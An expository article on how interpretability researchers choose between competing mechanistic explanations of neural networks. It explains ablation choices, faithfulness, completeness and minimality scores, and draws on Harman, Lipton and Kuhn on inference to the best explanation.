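# Choosing between competing mechanistic explanations of a neural network

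## Rival explanations of one network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. Such an explanation describes a procedure in which, for example, two parts detect different properties of the input and a later part combines them. Researchers sometimes arrive at incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case in which two teams studied networks that multiply the elements of a mathematical group and proposed contradictory mechanisms. The field has several numerical scores for comparing explanations, and philosophers of science have argued for much longer about how to choose between theories. Both bodies of work are relevant to whether a better score is a reason to believe an explanation.

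### Networks, components and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together a very large number of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, with a fixed nonlinear step in between. The multipliers are called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, but the intermediate numbers the network computes, called activations, change with the input.

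A researcher can read every weight and activation in a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the numbers have no labels for what they contribute. To organise them, researchers draw the network as a computational graph, with a node for each part and an arrow wherever one part's result feeds into another. A component is any piece of this graph that an explanation can refer to. It may be a neuron, which is a single unit with one activation, or a single connection between two parts. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, it may also be an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

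A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to some explanation, carries out a particular behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally as a piece of the network's graph that contains at least one path from input nodes to output nodes. The behaviour is usually narrow. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the well-known example of a group of interacting attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause, so that the network completes a sentence about Mary and John, in which John hands over a drink, with the name "Mary".

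### Ablation

To test whether a behaviour depends on a component, researchers ablate the component by overwriting its activation as the network runs, then check how the output changes. They can ablate a circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is lost, or ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much remains. Both methods need a replacement value because an activation can't be left blank. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

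Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to 8 on every input, and later parts of the network work properly only if they receive roughly that value. Suppose also that the small variations around 8 are unrelated to the behaviour under study. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which may disrupt the output and make the neuron look essential to the behaviour. Mean ablation keeps the activation at 8 and removes the variations. Resampling keeps the level and the usual amount of variation, and breaks only the link between the variation and the current input.

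That last property is the main argument for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would run just as well with the component deleted. Replacing the activations with those from a random other input tests directly for such information. In Redwood Research's view, zero and mean ablation replace the network under study with a slightly different one, with effects that are hard to predict. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network and repeats those experiments with mean ablation as a check.

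The choice of replacement value can greatly change a result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept the same circuit in a transformer and replaced everything else. The model's predictions survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 percent under resampling. The paper attributes the difference to some components outside the circuit that suppress the predicted answer. Zero ablation removes this suppression too, so the answer can score higher than in the intact network for reasons unrelated to the circuit's quality. The replacement value is only one of the decisions involved. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six, including how finely to divide the network into components and which text positions to ablate.

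An ablation result also reflects how the rest of the network reacts. Hu and colleagues point out that after researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary across inputs. They compare this with work on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. A drop in performance therefore shows that the behaviour responds to a change in the component, but doesn't show what the component computes.

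### What a mechanistic hypothesis contains

Méloux and colleagues split a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. A list of components gives only the "where". In their example, a vision system recognises rectangles using some parts that detect edges, others that detect right angles, and a final part that checks that there are four right angles. A mechanistic hypothesis is a simple computational graph together with a mapping between its nodes and parts of the network.

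In a small example from Redwood Research, a network takes in three numbers and has internal nodes A, B, C and D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second number is, and D computes whether at least one of those answers is yes. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number don't affect the behaviour. If one input starts with 5 and another starts with 8, A should give the same answer for both, so a researcher can test the hypothesis by moving A's activation from one run into the other and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

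How much such a hypothesis asserts depends on the kind of mapping. Redwood Research's version specifies only which nodes correspond, with no rule for whether an activation of, say, 0.7 at node A means yes or no. Méloux and colleagues use a mapping with such a rule, which assigns each pattern of activations to a value of a variable in the algorithm. Under their consistency condition, running the network one step and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm one step. A hypothesis with a translation rule is easier to refute because it can be wrong about the values as well as the wiring.

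### When two hypotheses compete

Two explanations of a network are rivals, or "incompatible" in the terms of Méloux and colleagues, only when they have the same explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. In the example with three numbers, a rival that differs in location would put the check on the first number in node C instead of node A. A rival that differs in algorithm would have the network pick the larger of the first two numbers and then check once whether that number is greater than 3.

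By contrast, the explanation "the network answers yes if either number is greater than 3" does not compete with an account of which neurons perform the checks, because the second adds detail to the first. Researchers describe networks in terms of single neurons, features (patterns of activation that stand for one property of the input), circuits, and the joint activity of many units. Hu and colleagues stress that these descriptions do not exclude one another.

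*Competition for Evidential Support*, by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, illustrates the general problem with an invented detective, Dan, who has to work out how a man died. The evidence is bruises, discoloured skin, broken glass and a piece of string. Poisoning and strangling are competing hypotheses, so Dan should accept poisoning only if it explains the evidence better. The hypothesis that the man died because his heart stopped does not compete with poisoning, since the poison may have killed him by stopping his heart.

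Harman also observed that competing explanations need not contradict each other. A murderer might poison a man and then strangle him, with both causes taking effect at the same moment. Similarly, a network can be redundant, with two separate sets of components each computing the answer. Two accounts that each name a different set are then both correct but incomplete, though a researcher who already has one adequate account will see little reason to look for the other. Harman tentatively proposed that two hypotheses compete if using one to fill in the other would yield a different explanation from the one the investigator had in mind. He admitted that he could not draw a precise line between filling in an explanation and changing it. Fixing the behaviour and the level of detail in advance, as Méloux and colleagues do, avoids much of this difficulty for networks, but it does not rule out redundancy.

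### Inference to the best explanation

Harman needed an account of competition for the form of argument he had named inference to the best explanation. In his original wording, quoted in the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates the pattern with the discovery of Neptune. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The theory might have been wrong, but Adams and Leverrier thought that an unseen eighth planet explained the deviation better, and observers later found one. The orbit of Uranus did not entail that such a planet existed, so, unlike in a deductive proof, the conclusion could have been false even if the premises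 were true.

*Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) corrects the slogan in its title on two points. Scientists sometimes accept none of the available explanations, and they sometimes accept several because these are compatible. In Lipton's more careful formulation, scientists infer "the best of the available competing explanations, when the best one is sufficiently good".

"Best" is ambiguous too. Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the one most probably correct, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were correct. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely correct but hardly explains anything. An account in terms of molecules and nerves would be lovelier, and both could be correct. Lipton argued that inference to the best explanation has content only if "best" means loveliest, since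 telling scientists to infer the likeliest hypothesis does not help them find it. He mainly claimed that scientists treat loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Whether they are right to do so is disputed.

Philosophers call the features that make an explanation lovely its explanatory virtues. Harman mentioned a few in passing, saying that the better hypothesis is simpler, more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc. Interpretability researchers have borrowed their list from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* names five characteristics of a good theory. A theory is accurate if its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories on related matters. It has scope if its consequences reach well beyond the facts it was first meant to explain.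 It is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused, and fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relations among known ones.

Kuhn did not think that the list settles disputes by itself, because each item is imprecise and different items can favour different theories. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler reworked it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time required a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in one sense. He needed one circle per planet to describe the rough pattern of planetary motion, where Ptolemy needed two, but calculating a planet's position took about as much labour in either system. Simplicity also has several meanings for explanations of networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who restate Kuhn's virtues for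 interpretability, distinguish between counting the entities in an explanation, measuring the information in its statement and finding the shortest program that generates it, and warn that these measures may rank explanations differently.

### Fit and truth

An account that fits, meaning that it predicts what researchers measured, is true only if the network also works the way the account describes. Two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps, so an account of one can fit the other's outputs without being true of it. For example, one program checks whether each of two numbers is greater than 3 and answers yes if either is, while another finds the larger number and checks only that one.

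| Input | Checks on each number | Larger number | Output of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | yes, no | 5 | yes |
| 8 and 0 | yes, no | 8 | yes |
| 0 and 5 | no, yes | 5 | yes |
| 2 and 1 | no, no | 2 | no |

The two programs give the same output for these inputs and for every other pair of numbers. If a network runs one of them, a description of the other would therefore fit its outputs perfectly but still be false. The programs differ in their intermediate records. The inputs "5 and 0" and "8 and 0" leave the same record in the program that checks each number, but different records in the program that finds the larger one. The inputs "5 and 0" and "0 and 5" leave different records in the first program and the same record in the second. A researcher who reads or replaces activations can therefore gather evidence that the outputs alone can't provide.

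Evidence from inside the network can still only show whether an explanation fits, though over a wider range of measurements. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and found that two different algorithms both matched its internal states perfectly by a standard test. Physics has comparable cases, such as special relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as making the same predictions. Philosophers who hold that we may believe relativity argue that it is the better explanation, usually because it does without an ether.

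Redwood Research scores a hypothesis by how little the network's performance changes under the replacements that the hypothesis permits. It offers this score as a "reasonable proxy" for how well the hypothesis matches the "real reasons" behind the behaviour, but acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

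## Faithfulness

Papers about circuits often report faithfulness, a simpler score than Redwood Research's. It measures how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. Faithfulness tests only the "where" of a mechanistic hypothesis, so two researchers who list the same components but disagree about what those components compute will get the same score.

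### Calculating the score

A researcher first needs a number that measures the behaviour. A language model gives every possible next word a logit, a raw score from which it calculates a probability. For the sentence about Mary and John, the usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many similar sentences. A difference of 0 means the two names are equally probable, and a difference of 4 means "Mary" is about 55 times as probable as "John".

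The researcher then ablates every component outside the circuit, runs the network on the same sentences and measures the difference again. A third measurement, with the circuit ablated as well, gives a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combine the three numbers in the usual way:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) ÷ (intact score − fully ablated score)

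Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit matches the intact network and 0 if it does no better than the baseline. Suppose the intact network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network scores 0 and the circuit scores 3.2. The circuit's faithfulness is 3.2 ÷ 4.0, or 0.80.

The baseline isn't always 0. For example, if the correct name comes first in most of the test sentences, a fixed tendency to favour the first name can persist under mean ablation and produce a positive score. Suppose the fully ablated network scores 1.0 under this second ablation and the same circuit scores 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1.0) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0), or 1.20. Without subtracting the baseline, it would be 1.15, and a circuit with no components would get 0.25.

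The choice of behaviour score also matters. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether models continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a word for a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word for a thing. In Qwen 3, a circuit with 1.74 percent of the model's connections chose correctly 97 percent of the time, but its faithfulness was 85 percent. Accuracy measures only which kind of word is preferred, not how strongly, so it can be almost perfect even when the preference is weaker than in the full model.

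### Scores above 1

A circuit can score higher than the intact network when the ablation removes components that suppress the answer, as in *Through the Looking Glass*. In the second example, the rest of the network might have been lowering the score from 4.6 to 4.0.

A faithfulness of 1.20 is no better evidence for an explanation than 0.80. The hypothesis should account for the network's score of 4.0, and the two values are equally far from a perfect match. Researchers could raise faithfulness by removing a correctly listed component that opposes the answer, but this would make the explanation less complete. A circuit can also have a faithfulness of exactly 1 and still be incomplete if it omits one component that helps and another that hinders by the same amount.

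Scores can also fall below 0, when a circuit does worse than the fully ablated network. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on a different task, recalling which object is in which box. Its faithfulness on that task was −0.17.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and much-studied measurement of faithfulness, for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Some of the circuit's 26 heads detect that a name has occurred before, others keep a final group of heads from attending to that name, and the final group copies the remaining name to the output.

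Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages taken over reference sentences. These sentences used the same templates as the originals but filled them with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The averages therefore preserve the grammar but not the information that a name is repeated. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved that information, because every one of them repeats a name, and would have supplied part of what the circuit's own detectors are supposed to compute.

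Over 100,000 sentences, the intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time. With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference differed from the intact model's by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. This percentage was calculated without subtracting a fully ablated baseline, so it isn't directly comparable with later normalised scores.

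The 87 percent also measures only what the 26 heads can do with the MLP layers intact. These layers, which process each text position separately, make up a large part of the network. Wang and colleagues left them running throughout, although the model could not perform the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct name. It came within 0.1 of the intact model, closer than the full circuit did. On faithfulness alone, a researcher would have chosen the smaller circuit. Wang and colleagues preferred the full circuit because the smaller one was easier to prove incomplete.

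### Dependence on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares the methods of seven earlier studies, including the one on indirect objects, and finds that no two match on all six choices it lists. Small, reasonable-looking changes to the method often changed a circuit's score significantly.

A faithfulness test can ablate whole components or single connections. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues specified the connections in their circuit but tested it by ablating whole heads. This left connections between circuit heads active even if the hypothesis did not mention them, so the test was less strict than one that ablates every unlisted connection.

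Researchers also choose the direction of the test. They can run the network on the original input and ablate everything outside the circuit, or they can run it on an input with a different answer and insert the circuit's activations from the original run, as Punzo and colleagues did for their connections. Both procedures test whether the circuit can produce the original answer. But in the second, information from the original input can spread from the circuit to components outside it, which may then help produce that answer.

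The paper concludes that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. With the replacement values that Wang and colleagues used, the rest of the network still supplies the grammar, and the circuit only has to supply the name. Under zero ablation, the rest of the network doesn't supply the grammar. A higher score is therefore no reason to prefer one of two rival circuits if their scores come from different ablations.

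### A circuit for learning from examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, report a case in which whether the test worked depended on the replacement values. They gave language models a prompt of twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label. Sentences about pleasant experiences might be labelled "foo" and those about unpleasant ones "bar", and the model then had to label a new sentence. Their behaviour score, the margin, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In the intact Qwen3-4B model, the margin was 0.55 with symbols such as "foo" and "bar", making the correct label about 1.7 times as probable as the other, and 1.14 with rarer strings such as "zorp" and "quil", making it about 3.1 times as probable.

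Gao and Gao's first circuit kept 67 of the model's 1,152 heads, along with the late MLP layers. They replaced the outputs of the other heads only at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Earlier positions ran as usual, including the steps in which, by their account, the model stores each sentence's type alongside its label. The test covers how the model reads this stored information, and they rely on separate experiments for how the model stores it.

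Gao and Gao first took the replacement values from averages over ordinary text. The circuit's margin fell to −0.88 with symbols and −0.79 with rare labels, so the model favoured the wrong label. But 67 random heads gave −0.79 and −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.81 and −0.82. The replacement values were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the test prompts. Gao and Gao think these values put the late layers in a state unlike any that arose in training. The test could not distinguish the proposed circuit from a random one, so the low score was not evidence against the proposed circuit.

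Gao and Gao then took replacement values from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. They also searched for heads they had missed and added 12, for a total of 79. A later study of labels that are real words, such as "animal" and "food", added 110, for a total of 189. The table gives the margins under resample ablation, calculated from the changes Gao and Gao report, and the resulting faithfulness under the normalised formula.

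| Heads kept | Margin, symbols | Margin, rare labels | Faithfulness, symbols | Faithfulness, rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact) | 0.55 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Circuit of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Circuit of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.33 |

Gao and Gao say the 79-head circuit keeps about 60 percent of the margin with both kinds of label, but the exact share depends on the formula. Dividing the circuit's margin by the intact margin gives 49 percent for symbols and 59 percent for rare labels. Subtracting the baseline first reverses the order, giving 59 percent for symbols and 51 percent for rare labels. The circuit clearly beats random heads under either formula, but a ten-point gap between two scores can come entirely from the baseline.

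Gao and Gao found a mistake in their own work that had a larger effect. Their data contained each prompt twice, with a different pair of labels each time. Their first resampling test took replacement values from the other copy of the same prompt. Those values contained the correct sorting of the sentences, which helped the circuit. With symbols, the 79-head circuit seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49, but it fell short by 0.28 after they corrected the pairing.

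The 189-head circuit still far outperforms the intact model with the corrected values. Most of the later-layer heads left out of the circuit together work against the correct label. Removing the leftover heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 with symbols and 0.99 with rare labels, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The result supports the claim that the 189 heads are enough to produce the right label, but the list doesn't fully explain why the intact model's margin is only 0.55 or 1.14, because it omits the heads that reduce that margin.

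### Averaging over inputs

Researchers combine results from many inputs into one faithfulness score in two ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, average the behaviour scores and then calculate one ratio. Punzo and colleagues calculate a ratio for each pair of sentences and then average the ratios.

The average of the ratios can differ considerably from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the baseline is 0 for two sentences. On the first, the intact network scores 6.0 and the circuit 5.4, a ratio of 0.90. On the second, they score 0.5 and 0.1, a ratio of 0.20. The average of the ratios is 0.55. The ratio of the averages is 2.75 ÷ 3.25, or 0.85, because the sentence with the larger scores has more weight.

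Averaging the ratios gives every sentence equal weight, but the result is unstable when the intact and baseline scores are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to 0. Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs on which the gap between these scores was larger than 0.5. They had already discarded every pair on which the model failed to make the intended distinction, which left 45 to 50 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. Their scores therefore apply to cases in which the behaviour clearly occurs.

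Neither method detects errors that cancel out across sentences. If the intact network scores 4.0 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 6.0 on one and 2.0 on the other, both methods give a faithfulness of 1, although the circuit's score is off by 2.0 on each sentence.

A circuit with high average faithfulness can also combine largely separate mechanisms for different tasks. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset split evenly between addition and the task with objects in boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, this mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found on addition alone. On the box task it reached 0.70, while the circuit found on that task alone reached 0.60. Yet the addition circuit failed on the box task, and the box circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 percent belonged to both single-task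 circuits, 15 percent only to the addition circuit and 55 percent only to the box circuit.

The same problem can arise within one task. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for recalling the first object in a list. Its faithfulness was 0.93, but only 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth object. A hypothesis about "recalling objects" would look good or bad depending on which positions the researchers tested.

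### Faithfulness at different sizes

The whole network always has a faithfulness of 1, because nothing is left to ablate. Researchers therefore often plot faithfulness against circuit size. They rank the components by estimated importance, then measure the circuit made up of the top 1 percent, the top 2 percent, and so on.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a shared set of tests for circuit-finding methods, summarises such a curve with two numbers, both described in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026). The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rises when a circuit outperforms the intact network. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so scores above and below 1 both count as errors, and a lower value is better. For judging explanations, CMD better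 matches what faithfulness is supposed to mean.

Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so the step from 1 to 2 percent of the components counts as much as that from 50 to 51 percent. But small circuits are the ones people have some hope of understanding, and with nearly every ranking, a circuit containing half the network already recovers the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a third summary that uses a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and caps scores at 1.

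The choice of summary can change which curve scores better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two curves for a model performing subject-verb agreement. One rose from the smallest circuits onward, while the other stayed at 0 until the circuit included about 1 percent of the components, then climbed past 1. The late curve had the better CPR, 1.01 against 0.94, and a very slightly better CMD, but the early curve did better on the logarithmic summary, 0.76 against 0.59. In a larger comparison on MIB, a rival method, MAttr, beat theirs on the logarithmic summary and on CPR, where its advantage came mostly from overshooting. Their method did far better on CMD.

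These summaries score a method for ranking components across a whole family of circuits. A researcher choosing between two hypotheses usually has two particular circuits and needs the scores at those two sizes. The sizes are comparable only if both hypotheses divide the network in the same way. Arora and colleagues studied verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, building circuits from either the outputs of the MLP layers or the individual neurons that each layer combines to make those outputs. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than the output circuits. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 of them gave almost perfect faithfulness.

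### Sufficiency and reliance

A high faithfulness score means that the listed components are sufficient to produce the behaviour on the tested inputs when the other components are set to the chosen replacement values. The intact network may still rely on something else. Ablating most of a network can activate backup components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name when the usual heads are ablated. A circuit built around backups could therefore be faithful even though they do little in normal operation.

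Vaidyanathan and colleagues found signs of this gap when they compared MAttr with the default version of their own method on fifteen model-task pairs. MAttr searches for components that preserve the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and its circuits were more faithful in eight pairs. The default version searches for components whose removal destroys the behaviour, and removing its circuits did more damage in twelve pairs.

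## Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can omit parts of the network that do the same work as the parts it includes. Suppose two attention heads, a and b, can each supply the right answer alone, while a third head, c, has no effect. Let the score F be 1 if a or b is running and 0 if neither is. The circuit {a} scores 1 with everything else ablated, the same as the whole network, so it is perfectly faithful. But ablating only a leaves the network's score at 1, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network depends on a. Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria, completeness to catch omissions like this one and minimality to catch circuits that include unnecessary parts.

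### The two definitions

Completeness compares the circuit C with the whole network M after removing the same components from both. For any subset K of the circuit's components, the incompleteness score is the absolute difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K). A circuit is complete if this score is small for every K.

For the circuit {a}, K can be empty or {a}. If K is empty, the test is the same as the faithfulness test, and the incompleteness score is 0. If K is {a}, nothing remains of the circuit, so its F is 0, but the network still has b, so its F is 1 and the incompleteness score is 1. The circuit {a, b} has an incompleteness score of 0 for every K, because it omits only the idle head c.

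The whole network is always complete, so completeness alone can't rule out unnecessary components. Minimality requires that, for each component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the other components such that, once K is ablated, ablating v as well changes the score F substantially. In the circuit {a, b}, ablating a alone has no effect because b remains. But if K is {b}, ablating a as well lowers F from 1 to 0, so a passes. Head b passes for the same reason. Head c fails because ablating it doesn't change F substantially for any K.

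A stricter version of minimality requires the circuit to fail whenever researchers remove any single component. The circuit {a, b} doesn't meet this requirement.

| Circuit | F of the circuit alone | Largest incompleteness score | Minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense | Every single removal breaks it | F of the network with the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
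| {a, b} | 1 | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 | no | no | 0 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present completeness and minimality as ways to encourage simplicity, and warn that a circuit can't always satisfy both along with faithfulness. In this example, only minimality favours a simpler circuit, since completeness requires including both of the interchangeable heads, a and b. The circuit {a, b} meets all three criteria under Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality, but no complete account of two interchangeable heads can meet the stricter definition.

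### Testing the indirect-object circuit

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a small share of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads both gave small incompleteness scores. They also ran a greedy search, which built a subset one component at a time to make the score as large as possible. This search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact model's logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

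Knocking out random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit, which lacks backup heads, was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. Completeness requires a low score for every subset K, so neither circuit is complete. This weakens the case for preferring the full circuit, which is better only under the knockouts that researchers would probably try first.

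To test minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for every head. For most heads, the rest of the head's class was enough, but a few needed a more careful choice. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its intact value, or about 0.04, which is a low threshold for including a component in an explanation.

A longer search over K can only make a circuit look less complete, because one bad K refutes completeness, and more minimal, because one good K is enough. Scores for rival circuits are therefore comparable only if researchers searched equally hard in both cases.

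The definitions also do not specify how small an incompleteness score or how large an effect must be. Statistical tests are one way to set these thresholds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024 for three related criteria they called equivalence, independence and minimality.

### Necessity, also called completeness

Many later papers use a single ablation instead of searching over subsets. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that testing too few subsets can make the estimate of completeness unreliable. As in several earlier papers, they ablate the whole circuit, leave the rest of the network running and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. This tests necessity, though these papers call it completeness.

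Arora and colleagues use the name in this way, with a formula normalised like the one for faithfulness:

"completeness" = (score with circuit ablated − fully ablated score) ÷ (intact score − fully ablated score)

A perfect circuit scores 0, because ablating it does as much damage as ablating everything. If the intact network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network scores 0, and ablating the circuit leaves 1.0, the result is 0.25. In the two-head example, {a} gets the worst score, 1, and {a, b} gets 0. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons came close to 0 on this measure.

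The baseline matters as much for completeness as it does for faithfulness. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that takes numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. They count a circuit as complete if ablating it pushes the model's performance on a chosen symbol below a threshold. After they ablated a 57-component circuit for addition, the plus sign was still among the model's top three guesses 99 percent of the time. But ablating every component they studied gave the same 99 percent, so this measure could not have shown a loss. Their logit score was 0.92 for the intact model, 0.21 with everything ablated and 0.23 with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues' formula turns these logit scores into a completeness score of 0.03, close to the perfect score of 0.

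Faithfulness and necessity are the two extreme cases of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which compares the circuit with the network after removing the same set of components, K, from both. K is empty for faithfulness and the whole circuit for necessity. A circuit can pass both tests and still be incomplete, because it can fail to match the network when K is only part of the circuit. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever at least two of three heads, d, e and f, are running. The circuit {d, e} is faithful, and it passes the necessity test because ablating it leaves only f, which isn't enough. But if researchers remove d from both, the circuit fails while the network still succeeds with e and f. This gives an incompleteness score of 1 and shows that the circuit is missing f.

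Necessity also can't replace faithfulness. If a network needs two heads at once, ablating either one destroys the behaviour, so a circuit containing just one of them gets a perfect necessity score even though it can't produce the answer on its own. Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern for three ways of combining inputs, which they call gates. An OR gate works if any of its inputs is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The smallest faithful circuit keeps one connection from each OR gate and every connection from the AND and ADDER gates, while the smallest circuit with perfect necessity keeps one connection from each AND gate and every connection from the OR and ADDER gates.

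This pattern suggests a way to find interchangeable parts that takes less compute than testing every subset. Researchers can ablate one part of an intact network, or restore one part of a fully ablated network. When heads a and b are interchangeable, ablating a alone has no effect because b still works, but restoring a alone brings the answer back. When the network needs both heads, ablating one removes the answer, but restoring one doesn't bring it back. Chen and colleagues run both procedures and classify connections by which ones detect them. Both detect ADDER connections. The procedures still miss some arrangements. In the network that needs two of three heads, neither procedure detects any of the heads, because ablating one leaves the two that the network needs, and restoring only one isn't enough.

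### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small when they ablated all three of the usual copying heads and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They identified the eight backups with the largest effect, and only four of these closely resembled the originals. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work without those parts.

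Self-repair of this kind makes necessity scores hard to interpret. If ablating a circuit does little damage, the circuit may be unimportant, or it may contribute most of the output in normal operation and have a good substitute. Completeness scores have a related problem. Suppose b is idle while a works and starts only when a fails. F has the same value for every combination of heads as it would if a and b worked at the same time, so the completeness scores are also the same. The circuit {a} then correctly describes what produces the answer in the intact network, but still has an incompleteness score of 1. Whether that counts against it depends on whether the hypothesis is meant to cover damaged networks too.

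Researchers can distinguish the two arrangements by holding b at its normal activation while they ablate a. The answer disappears if b is normally idle, but survives if b is normally active, because b keeps supplying it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues build a method on this idea, which they borrow from philosophical work on causation. They give the example of Suzy breaking a bottle with a rock a moment before Billy's rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits it, the bottle breaks only if she throws.

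Researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed during an ablation, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of which components after the ablated ones to fix. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads had a measured effect of 0.74 under simple ablation and the main copying heads only 0.14, so the backups looked more important than the heads they replace. Under the averaged test, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' score suggests that they have some effect in normal operation.

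The benefit for finding circuits was much smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a ranking method that ablates heads in groups and can hold later heads fixed, and compared it with ablating one head at a time. They measured necessity on a scale where higher is better and used their logarithmic summary to combine scores across circuit sizes. Across fifteen model-task pairs, their method averaged 0.65 with default settings, and the simpler method averaged 0.64. Choosing the best settings for each task raised their method's average to 0.67. Holding all eligible later heads fixed during training made the circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

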